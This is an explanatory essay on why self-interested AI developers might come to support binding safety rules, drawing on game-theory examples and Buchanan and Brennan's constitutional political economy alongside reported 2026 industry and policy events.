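# How self-interested firms come to adopt binding safety rules

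## Why is it puzzling that a competing firm would accept a binding safety rule?

On 30 November 2026 the heads of rival AI developers asked for limits on their own work for the second time in three months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, outlined a federal law that would let the government block the training or release of a model. Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, called for shared limits on superintelligent systems in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The same day, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed a British proposal for a global pact. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, recalled the earlier appeals of 12 September and wrote that the eleven weeks since had brought "no new laws, no real enforcement."

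No federal statute limited how an American company could train or release such a model. The Trump administration had spent the year trying to override state AI laws, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that even those attempts rested on an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but its sponsors were still rewriting it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In September, six technology chiefs had signed an accord with President Trump that AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described as voluntary. However, the European Union's AI Act requires developers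 of the most capable general models to evaluate those models and report serious incidents, and some American states have passed binding rules of their own.

Frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the most capable general AI models and compete for the same customers, researchers and money. Companies in that position commonly resist regulation. A firm can withdraw or rewrite a voluntary commitment on its own, but it cannot drop or ignore a binding rule at will, because someone else can detect and penalise a breach. The puzzle is why a firm that could rely on voluntary commitments would want a binding rule, and whether its own advantage is reason enough or someone has to act against self-interest first.

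### A race between two firms

Suppose two equally strong firms are each building their next model. Each can be careful, testing at length and holding the model back if something looks wrong, or it can rush, skipping most of that and reaching the market sooner. The numbers below are invented. Each is one firm's payoff as that firm values it, after subtracting its own losses from accidents.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
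|---|---|---|
| **Firm is careful** | 10 | 1 |
| **Firm rushes** | 14 | 4 |

Against a careful rival, rushing brings 14 instead of 10. Against a rival that rushes, it brings 4 instead of 1. So rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same table, and both firms end up with 4 when both could have had 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking does not get the firms out of it, since each can promise to be careful and each still earns more by breaking the promise. (Firms that face the same choice many times over have other ways of holding each other to their word.)

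Whether an authority's fine deters a firm from rushing depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance that the firm has to pay it. Rushing gains a firm 4 when its rival is careful and 3 when its rival rushes, so an expected penalty above 4 makes care the better choice in both cases. A fine of 20 with a one-in-four chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 5, which is enough. With a one-in-ten chance, the same fine gives an expected penalty of 2, and both firms keep rushing. If the expected penalty is between 3 and 4, a firm does best to rush when its rival is careful and to be careful when its rival rushes, so one firm may well obey while the other rushes and treats the fine as a business expense.

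With an expected penalty of 5, both firms are careful, neither pays the penalty, and each gets 10 instead of 4. A selfish firm therefore has good reason to want a rule that binds both. It has no reason to bind itself alone, because that would lower its payoff by 4 if its rival is careful and by 3 if its rival rushes.

Some of the companies' actions in November fit this arithmetic fairly well. Amodei asked Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, but Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days on its own, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Amodei called it an initial measure, so the short period may reflect caution about an untried idea as much as fear of rivals. OpenAI wanted common standards so that companies that take longer over testing do not lose out to faster ones. Anthropic also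 put off training its next model by at least six weeks, although waiting could help its rivals. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart."

Two years earlier, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) had argued more generally that without regulation, market incentives will probably push developers to underinvest in safety. It cites models of a winner-takes-all race in which firms sacrifice safety to come first. It also warns that negative externalities, meaning costs that fall on people outside the company, could exceed what a developer is able to pay. The table leaves out these costs, so even the outcome of 10 each may involve less care than the public would choose. A company that cannot pay for the worst harm it might do also cannot pay a fine of that size, so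 raising the fine beyond what the company can pay adds nothing to the expected penalty.

### Where the game could mislead

The puzzle depends heavily on the payoff of 14 for rushing alone. If a firm thinks a rushed model could easily ruin it, and so values rushing alone at only 9, it would prefer to be careful alongside a careful rival (10 against 9) and would rush only if it expected the rival to rush. Inspection without a fine might then be enough, because each firm needs only to know what the other is doing. AP reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four, which is a reason to use the lower number. Yet he also wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." That makes more sense if he expects somebody to gain by rushing even when everyone else is careful.

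Amodei believes competition can also reward care. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company adopts a responsible practice, researchers join it for that reason, and the employers they turned down copy the practice. He says he asks new recruits to tell those employers why they chose his company, and that this works "almost without fail". In the game, losing recruits and customers would act like a fine on rushing, and the loss would have to exceed 4 to deter the firm. Amodei does not think such losses are always enough. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him as saying that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

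The industry also has more than two firms. If a rule binds two developers but leaves a third free to rush, the two may get much less than 10 each, which is why firms that ask for rules tend to want them to cover everybody. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that models with openly published weights, many of them Chinese, trail the leading closed American models by little more than four months.

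Some observers see no puzzle. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry, or part of it, shapes regulation to its own commercial advantage. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that only large laboratories can absorb. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the companies have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety" about cheaper rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern is genuine but noted that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

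If a rule hurts rivals more than it hurts the firm proposing it, that firm can want the rule without caring about safety. This explanation deserves serious consideration, but it doesn't fit well with the six-week delay, which slowed only Anthropic. Anthropic might still have gained enough credibility from the delay to make up for the lost time, but outsiders cannot easily tell.

### Whose self-interest?

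The self-interest postulate is the modelling assumption that each actor pursues only its own advantage, defined separately from its choices. If a firm's interest meant whatever the firm chose, every choice would be selfish by definition and the postulate would explain nothing. A company's advantage can reasonably include profit, survival, and control over what it builds and who runs it. These can conflict. For example, a delay reduces profit but may save the company from a disaster that would close it. A law that lets the government block a model takes control away from a firm even if the government never blocks any of its models.

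A firm's decisions also depend on people inside and around it, who want different things. Founders may care about their life's work or their reputation, employees about their own safety as well as their pay, and investors mostly about the return. VandeHei and Allen relay reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Anthropic had sold shares to the public only two weeks before Amodei's essay, so part of the cost of any delay now falls on outside shareholders who had no say in it. The rise of more than 10 per cent in its share price on the day of the essay is poor evidence of what investors thought of his proposal, because the price was recovering from a fall the week before and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers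 Warn* dates the essay to that evening.

Saying that a company acted against its interest can therefore mean two things. Its founders may have spent shareholders' money on something the founders value, which is no sacrifice on their part, or particular people may have given up their own wealth or power. Amodei says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is the company's own account, and even if it is accurate, it does not show who bore the loss.

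### How binding is a rule?

Rules differ in how hard they are to escape, and it helps to arrange them as a ladder.

| Rung | Who can undo it | What a breach costs the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | The firm alone | Embarrassment |
| Joint pledge | Each signatory, for itself | Embarrassment, and perhaps the trust of the other signatories |
| Contract | The parties together | Damages, if the other party sues |
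| Audited standard | The body that sets it | A failed audit, and whatever depends on passing |
| Statute with penalties | The legislature | Fines or a ban, if the authority finds out and acts |

The safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published since 2023 are on the lowest rung of the ladder. The September accord is a joint pledge. Hassabis has proposed an AI counterpart to FINRA, the self-regulatory body that oversees American broker-dealers. The AI body would provide an audited standard if it could inspect its members. Law is the top rung, and Representative Greg Casar, who wants to outlaw superintelligent AI, argued for it in his reply to Amodei. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he said, according to Common Dreams.

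Published policies and joint pledges are voluntary commitments. Binding rules in the strict sense start with contracts, which let someone outside the firm make a breach expensive. An audited standard is binding only if a firm that fails the audit loses something it needs.

The order is rough because the expected penalty depends on detection as well as on the law's wording. A contract with a watchful customer can constrain a firm more than a statute that nobody enforces. A statute can also cover the wrong document. thezvi observes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and kept its own policy alongside it. In his view, the company treats its own policy as the real one, but the state can enforce only the framework written for SB 53.

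A government can also restrict one firm without setting a general rule. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to cut off access to its latest models in June 2026 after the Commerce Department invoked export controls against it, and that informal talks ended the restriction within weeks. The order bound Anthropic while it lasted, but it gave rivals no rule that they could expect to face themselves.

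### Proposing a rule, agreeing to it, keeping it

Constitutional political economy is the study of how people choose the rules under which they will later act. The American economist James Buchanan, who did most to found it, distinguished constitutional choices, which are about what the rules should be, from in-period choices, which are about how to act under rules already in force. A "constitution" in this sense can be the charter of a club or the rules of an industry as well as the founding law of a state. In the two-firm game, whether to have a penalty is the constitutional choice and whether to rush is the in-period choice. Buchanan treated agreement on rules as a form of exchange in which each party accepts limits on itself in return for limits on the others, much as each firm in the game would give up its chance of 14 for a secure 10.

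A safety rule works only if someone proposes it, the parties agree to it, and each firm complies. A theory can explain one of these stages but not another. If large firms profit from rules that small firms cannot afford, we can see why a large firm would propose such a rule, but hardly why a small one would agree to it. Similarly, a heavy fine explains why firms comply, but not who would take the trouble to create the fine.

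A firm that considers proposing a rule faces a public goods problem. A public good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped pay for it, and one member's use of it leaves no less for the rest. A rule that binds both firms is a public good for them. Suppose it is worth 6 to each. If drafting it and lobbying for it cost 7, neither firm will pay alone, although the rule is worth 12 to them together. Even if the cost is 5, each firm would rather be a free rider, enjoying the shared benefit while the other pays.

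Agreement looks easy in the game only because the firms are in equal positions. A developer that expects to win the race by a wide margin may prefer racing to accepting a binding rule. Legislators can also pass a statute without the firms' consent, in which case each firm chooses whether to support the bill, stay quiet or pay lobbyists to defeat it.

Once the rule is in place, a firm that can break it unnoticed can still get the payoff of 14. A firm may also fall short without planning to cheat. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and OpenAI followed. According to thezvi, both have let evaluators in but have not given them full access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

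## Why do theories of institutional design assume self-interested actors?

The assumption is much older than modern economics. In his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume repeated a maxim of political writers that anyone designing a government should suppose every man "a knave" who cares only about his private interest. Hume agreed with the maxim but thought it strange that it could be "true in politics" but "false in fact".

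Hume explained this assumption by arguing that people are generally more honest in private than in public life. A concern for honour restrains a person who acts alone, but a member of a party can count on his own side's approval for whatever helps it, and he soon stops minding what his opponents say. Assemblies also decide by majority, so if self-interest moves the majority, the whole assembly acts as if nobody cared about the public. On a company board of nine, five directors who vote only for profit can settle every question, whatever the other four believe.

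Hume's remedy was to divide power so that each group serves the public by pursuing its own interests. His example was the House of Commons, which controlled taxation and could have used that control to take over the king's powers one by one. He argued that it had not done so because the king had well-paid offices to give away, and most members would have lost by such a takeover. He added that the king also needed the help of the "honest and disinterested" members, so even in this example self-interest alone was not enough.

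In America, Alexander Hamilton took the maxim straight from Hume's essay, according to the National Constitution Center. Its best-known defence in modern economics is *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, chapter 4 of Brennan and Buchanan's *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They had already written about taxation and money on the assumption that politicians pursue their own wealth as business people do, and one reviewer had found "fascist" overtones in this view of human motives. They thought that many of their critics pictured government as a "benevolent despot" who does whatever the analyst recommends. An analyst who pictures government this way never has to ask why an official would follow the advice.

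### The same people in markets and in politics

Brennan and Buchanan insist on one model of behaviour for every institution in a comparison, because different assumptions about people can settle the result before the analyst has examined how the institutions work. For example, an analyst comparing self-policing by AI developers with public regulation will favour the regulator if she assumes greedy developers and devoted officials, but self-policing if she assumes responsible developers and officials who only want bigger budgets. People may still act differently in a market and in a ministry, but the analyst has to trace the difference to the rules, which make some actions more attractive than others, rather than assume that people become nobler when they take office.

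The argument from symmetry supports using the same model of motivation for business and government, but it doesn't establish which model to use. Assuming that everyone in both is generous would make the comparison just as fair, as Brennan and Buchanan admit. The argument works mainly against economists who already assume self-interest in markets but drop it when they turn to politics.

Kornhauser, a law professor at New York University, objected in *Virtue and Self-Interest in the Design of Constitutional Institutions* (2002) that institutions can affect motives. He pointed out that the Franciscans, who take vows of poverty, presumably attract different recruits from the Jesuits. An institution may also change what its members want. An analyst who treats motives as fixed will miss both effects.

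Kornhauser notes that Brennan and Buchanan could reply that a single theory should explain why certain people join certain institutions. This reply addresses recruitment but not changed preferences, which Brennan and Buchanan say economists cannot explain by their usual method. Kirchgässner (2014), in *The role of homo oeconomicus in the political economy of James Buchanan*, writes that Buchanan also accepted that people may show more concern for others in politics than in markets.

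Suppose rule A works better than rule B if everyone is selfish, and rule B works better if everyone is generous. Symmetry requires the analyst to apply the same model to both rules, but which rule she should choose still depends on which model she uses. She needs some reason other than symmetry to prefer the model in which everyone is selfish.

### Writing a contract for a rogue

Hiring a builder illustrates one such reason. A homeowner about to pay a builder a large sum in advance asks about his reputation, and would not hire him if she thought he was likely to cheat. Her lawyer still writes the contract as if he were "a rogue", to protect her in case he turns out to be one. A reader therefore could not judge the builder's real character from the contract. Whether a contract is worth paying for is a separate question, which depends on the costs.

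A developer can take the same view of a rival. Anthropic could believe that OpenAI intends to be careful and still want penalties that would work if that belief were wrong.

Adam Smith observed that we do not depend on the butcher's benevolence for our dinner, though he may well be benevolent. Brennan and Buchanan apply this point to rules in general. To find out whether an institution other than the market can also turn private interest to public benefit, an analyst has to suppose that the people in it look after themselves. If she supposes that they already cooperate, she has assumed away the problem the institution was meant to solve.

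An institution designed for selfish people won't necessarily suit everyone else. Kornhauser notes that if a kind butcher sells meat too cheaply, other people can no longer tell from the price what meat really costs. His stronger example is Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein's model of arbitration, in which a panel of expert judges decides a case. If each judge cares only about ending up on the winning side, no procedure secures the best result. If each cares only about a correct decision, the panel can settle into several patterns of voting, at least one of which is poor. If the judges care about both, some procedure leads only to the best result. A designer who assumed pure self-interest would reject that procedure, even though it works for judges with mixed motives.

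The homeowner's contract mostly avoids this problem, since its penalty clauses have no effect as long as the builder keeps to the contract. A safety rule can burden even careful firms, because audits and waiting periods take time and money, so a designer needs to know how many firms would have been careful without the rule.

Kornhauser observes that people who want to cause harm would do more damage than selfish people, and that even unpredictable people probably would. A selfish firm will avoid a disaster that would ruin it, and a large enough fine can deter it, but neither is true of a saboteur on its staff.

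People also make mistakes. The economist Dennis Mueller defended the assumption of self-interest by arguing that people would want the institutions they would choose if they were fully rational. Kornhauser replied that people who know they are not fully rational have reason to prefer institutions that account for their errors. For example, a fine may stop a firm from hiding a bad test result, but it does little to prevent a firm from misreading one by mistake.

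### When harm grows faster than misconduct

Brennan and Buchanan's most interesting argument is mathematical. They imagine that half of all monopolists charge the profit-maximizing price, while the other half are public-spirited and charge the competitive price. An economist guessing the price in an unfamiliar town does best to guess halfway between the two. But if she uses this average price to estimate the damage from monopoly, her estimate will be too low.

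If the demand curve is a straight line, the loss to society grows with the square of the distance between a monopolist's output and the competitive output. An output halfway between the competitive and profit-maximising levels therefore causes a quarter of the loss that a profit-maximising monopolist causes. The true average loss is half of what a profit-maximising monopolist causes, because half of the monopolists cause the full loss and the others cause none.

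The same thing happens with any misconduct whose harm rises in this way. Suppose that harm is the square of the deviation from a standard, and that half the actors in an industry follow the standard exactly while the other half deviate by 10.

| What the designer assumes | Deviation | Expected harm per actor |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is like the average actor | 5 | 25 |
| The actual mixture | Half 0, half 10 | 50 |
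| Everyone is a knave | 10 | 100 |

If harm is the square of an actor's deviation, and half of the actors deviate by 0 and half by 10, the expected harm is half of 0 plus half of 100, or 50. Squaring the average deviation of 5 gives only 25, because it leaves out the variance, which measures how far the actors are spread around the average. Expected harm equals the square of the average deviation plus the variance, and both are 25 in this case.

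If the designer wants to reason about a single imaginary actor, she should choose one whose harm is 50. That actor deviates by the square root of 50, or about 7, so he is worse than the average person but not as bad as the worst. This is all Brennan and Buchanan claim when they place the right model "somewhat closer to the worst-case pole" than average behaviour. They call the effect quasi-risk aversion because even a designer who is indifferent to risk will look cautious if she calculates the harm correctly.

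Suppose a rule would prevent a harm of 50 per actor, which is all of the harm, at a cost of 40. A designer who looks at the average actor expects the rule to prevent a harm of only 25, so she wrongly rejects it. A designer who assumes that everyone is a knave expects a harm of 100, so she would accept a rule that costs 70, which is more than the harm it prevents. Brennan and Buchanan recognise this danger and concede that the choice of a selfish model "is not innocent". A balanced-budget rule, for example, may restrain reckless politicians, but it may also stop far-sighted ones from steadying the economy.

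The right assumption depends on how common misconduct is. If harm equals the square of the deviation, and one actor in ten deviates by 10 while the rest deviate by 0, the average deviation is 1. An actor who deviated by 1 would cause a harm of 1, but the true average harm is 10. The imaginary actor should therefore deviate by the square root of 10, or about 3.2. In general, if a share *p* of actors deviate by *d* and the rest by 0, assuming the average deviation gives a harm of *p*²*d*², while the true expected harm is *pd*², so the right imaginary actor deviates by *d*√*p*. As misconduct becomes rarer, assuming the average deviation underestimates harm by a larger factor, but the right imaginary actor also becomes less like a knave.

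This argument depends on harm growing faster than misconduct. Suppose instead that any deviation above 3 causes harm of 100 and anything smaller causes none. An estimate based on the average actor, who deviates by 5, would then be too pessimistic. It would put the harm at 100, but the true average is still 50 because half the actors do not deviate at all. Some AI accidents might work like this, if a firm that skips one crucial test can do as much damage as a firm that skips them all.

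Kornhauser lists this argument but does not rebut it separately, saying only that the designer's special caution about very bad outcomes needs a defence. He does describe an alternative, in which the designer judges a rule under each theory of behaviour and weights the results by how likely she thinks each theory is. In the example, she would weight harms of 0 and 100 equally and arrive at 50 directly. She would not need to model an actor who deviates by 7, and no such actor exists in the industry. The arithmetic is therefore a good reason not to rely on the average actor, but a weaker reason to rely on any single actor. Still, if a designer has little idea how many knaves there are, one pessimistic model may be a sensible shortcut.

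### Who gets the power

Brennan and Buchanan also argue that power tends to go to people who will use it for their own purposes. Suppose a government auctions the right to be the only supplier of some good. A bidder who plans to charge as much as possible expects a profit of 100 and can bid nearly that much. A bidder who plans to charge the competitive price expects no monopoly profit, so she would lose whatever she paid for the right. The first bidder will normally win. Brennan and Buchanan expect something similar in politics, where the people who most want to control others will fight hardest for office. There may be many public-spirited citizens, but few of them may care enough to compete.

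People can also want power for unselfish reasons. Brennan and Buchanan say that the personal projects of people who win power may be "moral or otherwise". A founder who believes she would handle a dangerous technology better than her rivals may fight as hard to lead the industry as one who wants to be rich. Other people would have good reason to want checks on either founder. But a designer who assumed both cared only about profit would misjudge what would change the first founder's behavior.

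Kornhauser doubts that selfish people generally prevail. Pay, elections and methods of appointment all affect who seeks a post, and a government that hands out jobs as political favours will have different officials from one with a professional civil service. Even competition between firms may not favour the greediest. He cites work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms that maximise profit are certain to fail eventually, while some that do not maximise it may survive forever. He also worries that assuming self-interest could be self-fulfilling, since an institution designed for knaves might attract them. Brennan and Buchanan argue, following Thomas Hobbes, that even well-meaning people will act selfishly if they cannot trust enough of the others. That argument depends on the mix of people in the population, and it does not show that most of them are knaves.

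### A useful fiction

Brennan and Buchanan call the self-interested individual a "useful fiction" for comparing rules, and do not claim that it describes people as they are. They mostly set aside the question of how accurate the model is, though they think the factual case for it is weaker than some of their colleagues believe. They list behaviour that it cannot easily explain, such as voting in large elections, volunteering to defend one's country and paying income tax voluntarily.

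Theories of institutional design that assume self-interest still depend on some facts about people. People must regard their own interests, whatever those are, as different from other people's. The amount of selfishness also affects how useful such design is, because a society of mostly considerate people would gain less from rules that redirect selfishness. But these theories treat the historical record as an unreliable guide to motives. People's behaviour partly reflects the institutions they live under, so observing it isn't enough to show how the same people would behave under different ones.

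In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill similarly held that a constitution must assume that people will abuse political power, "not because it always is so" but because things naturally tend that way. Georg Vanberg quotes Mill in *Constitutional Design and Politics-as-Exchange* (2018) to support his own defence of the self-interest assumption, which is also methodological.

Buchanan kept explanation and design apart in his other work too. Kirchgässner finds that Buchanan used a narrow model of self-interest to compare sets of rules, but accepted that economists need a more open one to explain what people do. Kirchgässner also warns against reading the narrow model as advice on how to behave. In *Political Economy with a Normative Purpose*, a summary of Buchanan's work, Viktor Vanberg (2026) quotes him as dividing his field into two research programmes. In one, which Buchanan called the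 economic theory of politics, economists assume self-interest to study behaviour under existing rules. Buchanan said he had worked almost exclusively on the other, constitutional economics, in which they look for better rules.

According to Kornhauser, Brennan had rejected the position he once shared with Buchanan by the time he published a book with Alan Hamlin in 2000.

### Which defences survive?

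The philosopher Brian Kogelmann (2015), in *Modeling the individual for constitutional choice*, argues that every existing defence of the self-interest postulate fails. He names four: the symmetry, enterprise, increasing costs and crowding out arguments. He concludes that constitutional political economists are not justified in using the postulate until someone offers a better defence.

His labels seem to match the arguments in *The Reason of Rules*. "Increasing costs" fits the argument that harm grows faster than misconduct, and "enterprise" probably refers to the argument that the whole purpose of designing institutions is to redirect private interest. "Crowding out" appears to mean that selfish behaviour drives out better behaviour, rather than the more common claim that penalties weaken moral motives.

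Kogelmann's conclusion looks right as an objection to designing institutions only for selfish people. The symmetry argument is a sound reason to avoid rigged comparisons, but it supports a generous model just as well as a selfish one. Whether selfish people drive out or outbid the rest depends too much on the particular institution to justify a general assumption.

The other two arguments still support a more modest conclusion. The homeowner's lawyer is right to ask what a dishonest builder could do under the contract, even if the builder is almost certainly honest. And if harm does grow faster than misconduct, a designer who plans for the average firm will provide too little protection. So anyone proposing a safety rule should check how it would work with selfish firms, as well as with careful, mistaken or malicious ones, and should give the worst firms more weight than their share of all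 firms.

### Designing a rule and explaining its adoption

Defending the postulate of self-interest would not solve the puzzle about AI developers. Kornhauser separates four questions about a constitution. The causal question is why a society has the institutions it has. The consequential question is what effects they have. The ideal question is what institutions justice requires, and the design question is which ones would be best for a particular society in its present situation. Brennan and Buchanan defend the postulate as a useful fiction for comparing and designing rules. Their defence cannot establish whether self-interest led a group of firms to accept a rule, because that is a causal question.

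A homeowner's lawyer assumes the builder is dishonest in order to write good clauses in the building contract. But the contract exists because the homeowner wanted a house, could afford a lawyer and found a builder willing to sign. The clauses don't show that the builder was a cheat, or that fear of cheats was the only reason for the deal. Similarly, a statute with heavy fines and surprise inspections may be well designed for selfish developers, but its text doesn't show who was behind it. Public-spirited people may have written it and campaigned for it, or it may be the work of a selfish firm that expected the inspections to hurt its rivals more.

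Kornhauser notes that economists generally use their standard models of behaviour for the causal question as well. That is a reasonable place to start, but the models have to fit the evidence about who wanted a rule and what they stood to gain or lose. Kornhauser's example is the American Constitution. Small states and slave states both had an interest in a legislative chamber whose seats did not depend on population, and the framers had to give them something they would accept. The ideal constitution might not have had two chambers, so to explain why the real one does, a historian needs to know the actual interests of the people who were bargaining.

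The symmetry argument also raises a problem for Brennan and Buchanan, because if one model of behaviour must apply to every institution, it should apply to the people who write the rules as well as to those who live under them. A developer that would break a safety rule for profit would presumably also try to write the rule in its own favour. Brennan and Buchanan answer that selfish people will choose fair rules if they do not know what position they will occupy later. Kornhauser objects that people who draft real constitutions usually know their position quite well.

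## Can uncertainty about who will win lead selfish firms to agree on rules?

Brennan and Buchanan's claim that selfish people choose fair rules when they do not know their future position comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which Buchanan wrote with Gordon Tullock. In its sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock imagine a person choosing how a group will make decisions for years to come. She cannot tell whether she will be on the winning or losing side of a given decision, and expects to be on each side some of the time. She cannot count on gaining from a rule that favours one side, so even if she cares only about herself, she does best to choose the rule that works well for an average member.

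People are behind a "veil of uncertainty" when they don't know how a lasting rule will affect their own position. According to a post on the economics website Econlib, Buchanan's standard example is accident law. A driver knows a lot about herself, but not whether she will one day injure somebody or be injured. Nearly all drivers are equally unsure, so nearly all of them could agree on who should pay for accidents.

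The philosopher John Rawls proposed a similar device, the veil of ignorance, but his is a moral demand that people choose principles of justice as if they did not know who they were. An executive who accepted this demand would have to ignore that she runs the leading AI developer and choose as though she might be a rival or a member of the public. Buchanan's veil hides only what people really don't know, so Brennan and Buchanan say that nobody has to "shift moral gears" to choose behind it. But an executive who knows that her firm is ahead will use that knowledge. The two veils have the same effect only in the extreme case where people can foresee nothing about their own positions.

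Buchanan and Tullock thought that people choosing a constitution would usually be too uncertain about the future to profit from a biased rule. To profit, a person has to foresee which issues will come up and how they would turn out under a neutral rule. She also has to find a biased rule that helps her more on those issues than it hurts her on all the others, and get everyone else to agree to it. A developer might foresee enough to propose such a rule, for example strict tests only for the kind of model its rivals sell, but the rivals would refuse. If the developer asks a legislature for the rule instead, it doesn't need its rivals' consent.

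The theory is limited when an industry has a clear leader. Buchanan and Tullock concede that members of a dominant group would never, on economic grounds alone, choose rules that put others on an equal footing. For the theory to hold, people must have some prospect of changing places. Amodei's remark that American frontier developers are only months apart suggests that these firms have that prospect, at least for now.

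### What makes the veil thicker?

How a rule is written affects how well people can predict what it will do to them. Brennan and Buchanan describe a dairy farmer who opposes a cut in the support price of milk because he can work out what it would cost him. The same farmer might support a rule against political interference with any price, since its overall effect on him is much harder to predict. A general rule for AI would require outside tests of every model above a certain capability level, instead of restricting a type of model that only one company makes.

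Firms also find it easier to agree on a rule that will last. A developer that leads this year could be in third place in five years, so its current rank is a poor guide to how a ten-year rule will affect it. But AI changes so quickly that a permanent rule may soon cover the wrong models. If legislators solve this by making the rule easy to amend, each firm will expect to fight over it again soon and will judge it by its present position.

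A delay before the rule takes effect also makes its consequences harder to predict. Brennan and Buchanan compare a progressive income tax announced in advance with a tax on people's existing wealth. Everyone might conceivably agree to the income tax, but people with wealth can already see that they would lose from the wealth tax. A safety law that starts in three years would apply to models that nobody has built yet. In a race, though, firms could spend those three years rushing, and a firm that expects to have won by then has little reason to care about the law.

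AI also differs from Buchanan and Tullock's setting because their imaginary person faces a long series of decisions, so her wins and losses roughly balance out. If the AI race has one decisive winner, firms will have no later rounds in which to recover their losses, and a firm that likes its odds can refuse to give up its chance of winning.

### Four developers and one rule

Suppose four developers are considering a binding rule that would give each a payoff of 10. Without the rule, the leader gets 30 and the other three get 2 each. (These numbers are invented.) The group gets 40 in total with the rule and 36 without it. A firm that puts its chance of leading at *p* expects 30*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 28*p* without the rule.

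| Firm's estimate of its chance of leading | Expected payoff from racing | The same, with a 30% chance that the race destroys all payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| 35% | 11.8 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 16.0 | 11.2 |

A firm that rates its chance of winning at 25 per cent expects 9 from racing and 10 under the rule, so it accepts the rule. The two options are equal when 2 + 28*p* = 10, where *p* is the firm's estimate of its chance of winning, so *p* is about 29 per cent. Any firm that rates its chance higher will refuse.

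Now suppose that every firm rates its own chance of winning at 35 per cent. They cannot all be right, because the four chances must add up to 100 per cent. Each firm expects 11.8 from racing, so it refuses the rule, and the group ends up with 36 instead of 40. Such overconfidence is plausible in this industry, since people who doubted they could win would be less likely to start a frontier developer or invest in one.

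These firms care only about the average payoff. A firm that dislikes risk would accept the rule more readily. For example, a firm whose satisfaction rises with the square root of its payoff would refuse only if it rated its chance of leading above about 43 per cent.

A shared danger has a similar effect. If a race without the rule has a 30 per cent chance of destroying all payoffs, and the rule removes this danger, racing is worth 0.7 × (2 + 28*p*). The threshold rises to about 44 per cent, so the four firms that put their chance of winning at 35 per cent now accept the rule. If a 10 per cent chance of disaster remained even with the rule, the rule would be worth 9 and the threshold would be about 39 per cent.

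In this calculation, a firm that loses everything gets 0. That may be accurate for a company, but its founders and employees could also lose their lives. A founder who counts a disaster as a loss of 40 would expect 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 40 = 9 from racing even if she were certain to lead, so she would accept the rule without any veil. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about rival states. In their model, a pause is in each state's own interest if the harm from losing control of a superintelligent system is large enough compared with the benefits of winning.

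### Paying the firm that would lose

A rule that benefits the group can still harm one member, who will need compensation. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a factory whose smoke dirties the surrounding houses. If the smoke costs the residents more than a filter would cost the factory, a tax on the residents could pay for the filter and leave everyone better off.

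Suppose one of the four developers really has a 40 per cent chance of leading, the others have 20 per cent each, and there is no danger of disaster. The strongest firm expects 13.2 from racing, so it refuses a rule that gives each firm 10. The others expect 7.6 each from racing. If all four adopt the rule and each of the others pays the strongest firm 1.5, it ends up with 14.5 and they keep 8.5 each, so all four gain. The payment could be computing power or patent licences instead of cash.

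Side payments work here because the firms agree about who is likely to lead. If each of the four instead puts its own chance of leading at 35 per cent, each wants at least 1.8 in compensation and none thinks it should pay.

Bargaining can also use up the gain from an agreement. Buchanan and Tullock argue that when everyone must consent, each member can try to claim the whole benefit by holding out. They weigh the effort needed to reach agreement, which rises steeply near unanimity, against the harm a member may suffer from decisions made without her consent, and conclude that the best rule for many purposes requires less than unanimity. A pact among AI developers could take effect once three of the four had signed, which would stop the last firm from holding out for a large payment but leave it free to race.

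Firms may also agree that they need limits without agreeing on which ones. Buchanan and Tullock describe several owners drilling into the same pool of oil. An owner with unusually modern equipment may support a collective limit on drilling but vote against the quota the majority prefers, because a different quota would suit him better. A developer with unusually good safety tests might likewise want a law requiring testing but object to a fixed waiting period.

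### What happens when rivals learn who is ahead?

The four overconfident developers could correct their estimates by telling each other how advanced their models are. But if this revealed that one of them had a 60 per cent chance of leading, that firm would want a large payment before accepting the rule. According to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), sharing this information could also make the race more dangerous.

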